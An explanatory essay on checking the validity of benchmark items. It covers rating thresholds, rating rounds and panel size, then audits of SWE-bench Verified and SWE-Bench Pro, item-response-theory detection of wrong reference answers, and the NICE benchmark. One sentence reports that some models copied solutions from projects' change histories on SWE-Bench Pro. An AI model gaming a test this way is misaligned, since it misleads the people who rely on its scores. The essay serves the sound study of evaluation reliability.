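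A formula that combines the mean and the count can be weaker than either. Ghasempour and colleagues also asked ten participants to rate each item's importance from 1 to 5. They multiplied the share of 4s and 5s by the mean and kept items that scored above 1.5. An item with four 5s and six 3s would score 0.4 × 3.8 = 1.52 and pass, even though most raters hadn't called it important. It is better to apply the two rules separately and investigate any item that passes only one.

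Questions and answers also need separate thresholds, because a combined score could hide answers that are weaker than the questions. Halek, Holle and Bartholomeyczik (2017) did this in *Development and evaluation of the content validity, practicability and feasibility* for a tool that helps nursing-home staff understand the behaviour of people with dementia. They found that 84% of the question ratings met the standard, compared with 69% of the answer ratings.

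### How often chance decides

An item's true mean is the average score it would get from a very large number of similar raters. A real panel's average is only an estimate of that mean, so by chance a weak item can pass or a good one can fail.

Suppose ratings of the same item have a standard deviation of 1, which is about what the published figures imply for the validity ratings of the adaptive learning items in NICE. The average of ten ratings then has a standard error of 1 ÷ √10, or about 0.32. An item with a true mean of 3.0 reaches 3.5 only if its average is at least 0.5 points, or 1.58 standard errors, too high. This happens about 6% of the time, using a normal approximation. The table compares this item with a better one whose true mean is 3.8.

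| Raters | True mean 3.0: passes one criterion | True mean 3.8: passes one criterion | True mean 3.8: passes three independent criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 66% | 29% |
| 5 | 13% | 75% | 42% |
| 10 | 6% | 83% | 57% |
| 20 | 1% | 91% | 75% |

Requiring 3.5 on each of three criteria is demanding, as the last column shows. With ten raters, an item that deserves to pass on all three fails at least one 43% of the time if the scores are independent. The real figure would be lower, because raters who like an item's wording often like its answer too. If the three scores always rose and fell together, the item would fail only 17% of the time.

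The approximation is too optimistic for very small panels. Two raters can reach an average of 3.5 with a 3 and a 4. If each rater has a 7%, 24%, 38%, 24% and 7% chance of giving an item a 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 respectively, the item's true mean is 3.0. Two raters will still pass it about 37% of the time. This matters for the internal round in NICE, which had only two raters.

### How repeated rating lets weak items through

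A good revision can raise an item's true mean, but rating an item several times also gives it more chances to be lucky.

If revisions do not improve an item and its true mean stays at 3.0, its chance of passing at least once in three attempts, with ten new ratings each time, is 1 − 0.943³, or about 16%, compared with 6% for one attempt. With two raters, the chance over three attempts is 56%. If attempts are unlimited, almost any item will eventually pass.

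The bias is worse if only the raters who gave low scores judge the new version, as in NICE's third round. Suppose an item gets seven 4s and three 2s, for a mean of 3.4. If one of the three low raters raises their score to 3, the mean becomes 3.5 and the item passes, even though the other two still think another option fits equally well. If each of the three has a 30% chance of raising their score by a point because they are tired of objecting or want to acknowledge the writer's effort, and none lowers it, the item passes about 66% of the time without getting any better.

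The seven raters who gave 4s scored the old version and haven't read the new one. If they don't rate it too, the final average can reflect the improvements the critics noticed but miss any problems these seven would have found.

Raters may also move towards the majority if they know its view. El Guessabi and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer in rounds and see a summary of the group's anonymous answers between rounds. Variables that more than 75% of the experts rated 4 or 5 were accepted, and those with 60% to 75% went to a second round. With 16 experts, a variable with 12 favourable ratings needed only one more to be accepted. A dissenter who changed their rating may have found a good reason in the summary, or may only have seen that they were outnumbered.

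Lynn advised having the same experts judge a revised version. Halek and colleagues discussed the new version with healthcare workers instead, because their ten experts didn't have time for a second round. Developers can ask the original critics to confirm in writing that the writer has dealt with their complaint, and use a fresh panel of the same size for the scores that count towards the threshold.

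A fresh panel should rate a random sample of the items that passed as well as those that failed, because an item can pass or fail by chance. *Sample records for content validity index*, a collection of abstracts, includes a study that checked a British questionnaire about children's pain for use in Australia. Ten nurses rated its 68 items, and 31 had an I-CVI below 0.78. Five pain experts then reviewed those 31 items. Their review could rescue items that had failed by chance, but it couldn't catch any that had passed by chance.

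Developers should set a limit on rounds before they begin, perhaps two, and drop any item that still fails. If they want three, they can raise the threshold to offset the extra chance to pass. With ten raters, a standard deviation of 1 and a threshold of about 3.65 in each round, an item whose true mean stays at 3.0 has a 6% chance of passing at least one of the three rounds. The higher threshold also makes a good item more likely to fail in any one round.

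Researchers should publish the first-round scores of every item in the pool, including rejected ones, along with the number of rounds each item went through and who rescored it. Qi and colleagues publish only final scores, so a reader can't tell an item that ten people liked in the first round from one that reached 3.5 after several rounds.

### QISCIT, from draft to final test

Durkin, Lin and colleagues (2025) give a much fuller record in *QISCIT*. QISCIT is a multiple-choice test of quantum information science for students who haven't studied advanced mathematics. Eleven experts in physics, computer science, engineering and chemistry reviewed it separately in two rounds. They answered each question and rated its relevance from 1 to 4.

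Durkin and colleagues set the minimum I-CVI at 0.78. With 11 experts, this means nine favourable ratings, since eight give only 0.73.

| | First round | Second round | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 22 | 34 | 31 |
| Average I-CVI | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Experts' average accuracy | 87% | 89% | 91% |
| Questions dropped afterwards | 2 | 3 | – |

After the first round, the team revised 18 of the 20 remaining questions and wrote 14 new ones on topics the experts had suggested. The same experts then rated all 34.

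Only two of the five dropped questions fell below the 0.78 threshold. The other three each had an I-CVI of 0.82, but the experts' accuracy on them was only 64% or 73%. Most of the experts rated these questions relevant, yet several experts chose an answer the writers counted as wrong. A team that collected only relevance ratings would have kept all three.

Durkin and colleagues didn't set a minimum accuracy and also considered comments. This let them keep questions that were difficult for good reasons, including one an expert called "tricky", but it makes their decisions harder to reproduce. For example, they dropped two questions with 64% accuracy but kept another after changing it.

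That third question originally started with two quantum bits in state 1. One expert objected that nobody starts from that state, so the team changed it to 0, which also changed the correct answer. There was no third round, so the panel never rated or answered the final version. The change may well be right, but the question's published scores are for the earlier version.

The rising averages also call for some caution. The last increase, from 0.95 to 0.97, came entirely from removing three questions. The larger increase between rounds could reflect better questions, but the experts may also have rated the test higher because it had adopted many of their suggestions. A second panel could have separated these effects. Durkin and colleagues released all three versions with the I-CVI and accuracy for each question, so readers can trace what changed.

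### Strict and lenient thresholds

A strict threshold removes more weak items, but it can also remove many sound ones. For example, a pool might contain 150 sound items with a true mean of 4.0 and 50 weak ones with a true mean of 3.0, rated on one criterion with a standard deviation of 1.

| Panel and threshold | Sound items kept | Weak items kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2 raters, 3.5 | 114 | 12 |
| 10 raters, 3.5 | 141 | 3 |
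| 10 raters, 4.0 | 75 | 0 |

Raising the threshold from 3.5 to 4.0 removes the last three weak items but also removes 66 sound ones. Increasing the panel from two raters to ten keeps more sound items and fewer weak ones. A developer with money to spare should usually spend it on more raters before raising the threshold.

In *Psychometric properties of the Korean version of the Health Literacy on Social*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2019) had ten nursing professors rate the 33 items of a translated questionnaire about social causes of ill health. Eight items fell below the paper's minimum I-CVI of 0.78, so applying that threshold strictly would have removed about a quarter of the questionnaire. Cho and colleagues kept all eight, arguing that only values below 0.50 are unacceptable. Changing the standard after seeing the scores defeats the purpose of having one, though dropping items would also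 have made the translation harder to compare with the original.

They then gave the questionnaire to 660 workers and calculated how closely the answers to each item correlated with the total for the others. The item with the lowest I-CVI, 0.50, also had the lowest correlation, 0.32. But the other seven items below the threshold had an average correlation of 0.47, almost the same as the 0.49 for the 25 items that passed. A strict cut-off would have removed these seven too, although by this measure they worked about as well as the items that passed. An item can correlate well with the others and still be irrelevant, so these results don't prove that the professors were wrong about the seven.

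A strict threshold is more likely to remove hard items and items about contested matters than other items. Experts make mistakes on hard items and disagree about contested ones, so both tend to get lower and more varied scores. In NICE, the communication items have an average reliability score of 4.0, compared with 4.5 for the self-consistency items. If the item averages are roughly normally distributed, raising the threshold to 4.0 would remove about half of the communication items and hardly any of the self-consistency items.

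The communication items were also the hardest in the benchmark. The five models ranked the responses correctly 42.8% of the time and the 14 people 51.8%, each group's lowest average in any dimension. Removing half of these items would probably raise the overall scores and could hide the weakness that Qi and colleagues present as their main finding. A lenient threshold could exaggerate that weakness by keeping items with debatable answers.

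Developers can reduce both risks by using two cut-offs. With ten raters, they might keep items with at least eight favourable scores, drop those with five or fewer, and review the rest. An objection about bias should also lead to a review, whatever the item's total. If a review finds that an item is clear but experts disagree about its answer, developers can move it to a separate set of contested items and report how models answer those items without counting any answer as correct.

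## Reopening items after the models have been tested

Suppose ten raters approve the Sam item, and after the developers lock the ratings, eight of ten strong models choose "Relieved" for much the same reason. Seeing this result during screening could have swayed the raters, as results swayed the peer reviewers in earlier experiments. Once the ratings are locked, the result is a good reason to reread the scene. But models also fail sound items, so their failure doesn't prove that the item is flawed.

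### SWE-bench Verified from 2024 to 2026

SWE-bench is a set of programming tasks taken from real problem reports in 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets the report and the project's code and must write a change that fixes the problem. Hidden tests then check whether the problem is gone and everything else still works. These tests come from the project's own fix, so they can reject a different fix that is also correct.

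OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 of these tasks. Three of them separately reviewed each task and rated two possible faults from 0 to 3: a vague description and tests that reject valid solutions. OpenAI excluded a task if any reviewer rated either fault 2 or 3. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for unfair tests. In all, the screening removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. OpenAI kept 500 of these, including as many as possible that would take a developer more than an hour.

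GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the screened one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in at least 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

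| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a detail of the original fix | 35.5% | The tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions |
| Tests check for something the description leaves out | 18.8% | The original fix solved three problems, but the description covers only one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | – |

All 82 tasks had passed a screening in which any one of three reviewers could exclude a task. A reviewer who reads the tests beside the official fix can easily overlook that the tests depend on a function name from that fix. A model that uses a different name in its own fix fails immediately.

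### Why the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 tasks

OpenAI audited these 138 tasks because a model had trouble with them. Unfair tests cause failures, so they should be more common among tasks the model failed than among tasks it solved. The 59.4% rate therefore can't be extended to the whole benchmark, which would give 297 faulty tasks. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 tasks it didn't cover may include more. If 5% of the unaudited tasks were faulty, the total would be about 100, or 20%.

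The audit also had no comparison group. Six engineers are more likely than three to object to something, even in a sound task. If the six had also reviewed 50 tasks that o3 always solved, without knowing which were which, readers could see how often they objected to those tasks too.

Solved tasks can be faulty too. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the idea that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 of the software. The model had apparently learned this from public material during training, so it solved the task partly from memory.

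OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 after auditing the replacement too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined the tasks and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Five engineers each judged every flagged task before seeing the filter's analysis of it. They identified 249 broken tasks (34.1% of the benchmark). A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, identified 200 (27.4%).

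These percentages describe the whole benchmark, but they are calculated as if all 445 unflagged tasks were sound, and OpenAI doesn't report checking a sample of those tasks. The audit looked for tests lenient enough to let incomplete fixes pass, but some undeserved passes have other causes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

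### When stronger models do worse

If an item's reference answer is wrong, better models should match it less often, because they are more likely to find the right answer. Land and Bikel (2026) used this pattern to search for faulty items in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that jointly estimates the ability of test takers and the properties of items. Land and Bikel applied it to 114 models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some items were multiple-choice questions, and others asked which of several responses was best.

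They fitted a curve with four parameters to each item:

> Chance of matching the reference answer = c + (d − c) ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is how sharply the chance changes with ability. The floor, c, is the chance for a very weak model, and the ceiling, d, is the chance for a very strong one. The ceiling should be near 1 for a sound item, but may be near 0 for an item with a wrong reference answer.

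The table shows two invented items with four options each. Both have a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25, the chance of guessing correctly.

| Model's ability | Ceiling of 1 | Ceiling of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (weak) | 34% | 22% |
| 0 (average) | 63% | 13% |
| 1 (strong) | 91% | 3% |

Land and Bikel first estimated the models' abilities, using items on which the generally better models tended to do better. They then fitted every item's curve twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0. They flagged an item if the second curve fit the models' answers better, which was the case for 874 of the 19,164 items they could analyse.

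Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or "subjective" (more than one answer was acceptable), compared with 3% of unflagged items. One flagged question asks how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The right answer is 240, but the reference answer is 150 and 240 isn't among the options. The mistake came from an older benchmark, GSM8K, and nobody corrected it when the question was reused.

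Most items are unflagged, so even a 3% rate means that about 550 of the 18,290 unflagged items would be faulty or subjective, compared with about 710 of the flagged ones. Developers who reviewed only the flagged items would therefore miss more than two in five of the faulty or subjective items.

The method also can't analyse an item that every model gets wrong, because there is no difference between strong and weak models to fit. Land and Bikel checked 27 such items by hand. They judged 22 to be mislabelled and five to be subjective, so none was simply hard.

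### How far to trust the 81%

GPT-5.4 assigned most of the labels behind these percentages after reading arguments from strong models for and against each reference answer. Land and Bikel checked only the higher-scoring flagged items by hand, and found that GPT-5.4 sometimes accepted a reference answer when "subjective" would have been more accurate.

More seriously, the flag and the verdict aren't independent. An item is flagged because strong models reject its reference answer, and another strong model then decides whether they were right. If strong models share a misconception, both steps will be wrong. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models tested. Leaving it out barely changed which items looked suspicious, but that doesn't rule out a misconception it shares with the others.

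A hard but sound item can produce the same pattern as a faulty one. When a question has a tempting wrong option, weak models may guess and sometimes be right, while stronger models reason their way to the wrong option. This may explain why the method flagged six of 165 questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions written and checked by experts. A flag should therefore lead to a review before anyone changes the reference answer.

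The method also needs many models. With all 114 models, 98% of the 100 most suspicious items were mislabelled, excluding subjective items. With seven models, the figure fell to 71%, and counting how many models missed each item did slightly better, at 75%. Most benchmark developers test only a few models, so they can start with that count.

Matching too many wrong answers can also be a warning sign. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that scores other models' responses, agreed with 78% of the flagged reference answers on one type of task, while similar models agreed with 38%. The Skywork model may have been trained on data that overlaps with the benchmarks, but Land and Bikel can't confirm this because the training data isn't public.

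### How checking only failures inflates a score

When developers recheck only the items a model failed, their corrections can raise its score but rarely lower it. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 100 of them with wrong reference answers, and a model gives the truly right answer to 70% of the faulty items and 70% of the rest. Its score should be 700.

The model gets 630 points on the 900 sound items. On the 100 faulty ones, its 70 right answers earn no points, but five of its 30 wrong answers happen to match the wrong reference answers, so its total score is 635.

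Reviewers now examine the model's 365 failures, of which 270 are real and 95 are due to faulty items. If they find and correct every faulty item, the model's score rises by 70 points to 705. This is five points too high, because nobody checked the five undeserved passes.

Real reviewers also make mistakes, especially if they have just read a persuasive answer from the model. If they wrongly accept the model's answer on 10% of its 270 real failures, it gains another 27 points.

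| Stage | Score |
|---|---|
| What the model deserves | 700 |
| Before the audit | 635 |
| After perfect repair of its failures | 705 |
| After repair with 27 wrongly accepted answers | 732 |

The 27 mistakes also lower other models' scores if the reviewers replace the reference answers. A second model that is equally good, and whose right answers are spread evenly over the items, loses credit for about 19 right answers. It scores about 678, which is 54 points below the first model, although neither is better. HLE-Verified could have a similar bias because its reviewers saw models' solutions.

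### Mixing flagged items with random ones

The remedy is to mix the flagged items with a random sample of the others, including items that models passed, and give them all to new raters. The raters shouldn't know which items are flagged or how any model answered. They solve each item first, then see the reference answer and a rival answer, unlabeled and in random order. The rival can be the answer most models gave if the item was flagged, or a common wrong answer if most models passed it.

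The random items show how often raters object when there is no particular reason for suspicion. If the raters reject 30% of the flagged reference answers and 25% of the random ones, the flag has added little, and either the benchmark has many faults or the raters are very strict. The random sample may also catch some undeserved passes, but it won't catch them all. In the example above, only five of 635 passes were undeserved, so a sample of 100 passes would probably contain one or none.

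In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) compared flagged pairs with random ones when auditing HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot responses. They flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs because seeing similar pairs changed a language model's confidence in the human choice unusually strongly. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then found fault with 31.5% of the flagged pairs and 18.4% of the random ones.

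The flag was useful, since flagged pairs were about 1.7 times as likely to be faulty as randomly chosen ones. But without the random pairs, readers might have credited the flag with the whole 31.5%. If 18.4% of the whole test set is faulty, the flag caught only about 140 of roughly 1,570 faulty pairs.

Both percentages depend on how strict the judge is. When Song and colleagues had two more models judge the flagged pairs, all three gave the same verdict on only 48% of them. The difference between flagged and random pairs is more trustworthy than either percentage because the same judge assessed both groups. Establishing how many of the labels are wrong would still require human raters.

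### Blind choices in Tampered ML

Ebadian and colleagues had people review both items that models had solved and items that models had missed. Each reviewer first chose the sounder of the two research proposals in a pair without knowing which contained the added flaw. The form then showed the flaw, and the reviewer decided whether the item was valid. The table groups the items by how many of the three strongest models had solved them in both presentation orders.

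| Models that solved the item | Items in the benchmark | Items reviewed | Reviewer chose the original | Reviewer later judged the item valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 290 | 79 | 51% | 66% |
| One | 229 | 43 | 60% | 74% |
| Two | 376 | 47 | 64% | 94% |
| All three | 963 | 41 | 66% | 93% |

On items that all three models missed, the reviewers chose the original 51% of the time, about as often as they would by guessing. On items that all three solved, they chose it 66% of the time. This 15-point gap could mean that more of the missed items were faulty, but it could also arise if they were harder. With so few items, it could also be due to chance.

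The later verdicts differ more clearly, at 66% and 93%, but by then the reviewers had read the official explanation of the flaw. In 73 cases the reviewer had first chosen the tampered proposal, and in 46 of these they then called the item valid. Some had probably recognised their own mistake, while others may have deferred to the explanation. Each item also had only one reviewer.

Because the sample covers all four groups, Ebadian and colleagues could derive their 86% estimate for the whole benchmark from it. The reviewers judged 166 of 210 items valid, or 79%, but the sample contained too many hard items. Weighting each group by its size in the benchmark corrects for this:

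> (290 × 52/79 + 229 × 32/43 + 376 × 44/47 + 963 × 38/41) ÷ 1,858 = 86%

The same calculation is impossible for the SWE-bench Verified audit, which has no figure for the tasks that o3 consistently solved.

### NICE's ratings compared with its results

Qi and colleagues publish average ratings and average accuracy for each of the 11 dimensions in NICE, so readers can look for dimensions where both are low. Communication, the hardest dimension for both models and people, also has the lowest ratings for reliability and neutrality.

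| Dimension | Reliability rating | Neutrality rating | Models' accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 4.0 | 4.2 | 42.8% | 51.8% |
| Emotional utilization | 4.1 | 4.4 | 95.6% | 82.7% |
| Observational imitation | 4.4 | 4.7 | 63.9% | 60.7% |
| Self-consistency | 4.5 | 4.5 | 72.2% | 58.3% |

This suggests that some communication items have unclear wording or debatable rankings, which could lower both the ratings and the scores. But the other dimensions don't follow this pattern. Emotional utilization, which tests whether a model can reason about feelings and respond to them, has the second-lowest reliability rating, yet models are most accurate on it. Across all 11 dimensions, the correlation between reliability ratings and models' accuracy is about 0.30. Without communication it is about −0.49, so the correlation is positive only because of that one dimension.

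The models' ranking is another reason to check the communication items. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 have the highest overall scores (78.8% and 78.6%) but the lowest communication scores (38.9% and 36.1%). Claude Opus 4.7 has the lowest overall score (71.1%) and the highest communication score (50.0%). Qi and colleagues take this as a sign that communication is a relatively separate skill, but Land and Bikel use the same pattern to find wrong reference answers. There are only 12 communication items, and the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude is less than two items, so the pattern may not indicate either a separate skill or wrong answers.

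The participants' results offer some support for the reference answers. The 14 participants beat the models by nine points on communication, the only dimension with a clear human lead. In the item about a first meeting, ten of them ranked the 180-degree bow as the worst response, as the reference answer does. GPT-5.5 and Claude ranked it second in every run, and GPT-5.5's explanation described the bow as polite. The models seem to have missed something in this item that most participants noticed. But the participants got almost half of the communication items wrong, and the published averages don't show whether those were the items that the raters had doubts about.

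Qi and colleagues could investigate this by giving new raters the 12 communication items mixed with 12 from other dimensions, without the reference rankings or any model's answers. The raters would rank the responses and explain their choices, then read the official reasoning. Their reactions would help show whether the items are hard or the answer key is flawed.
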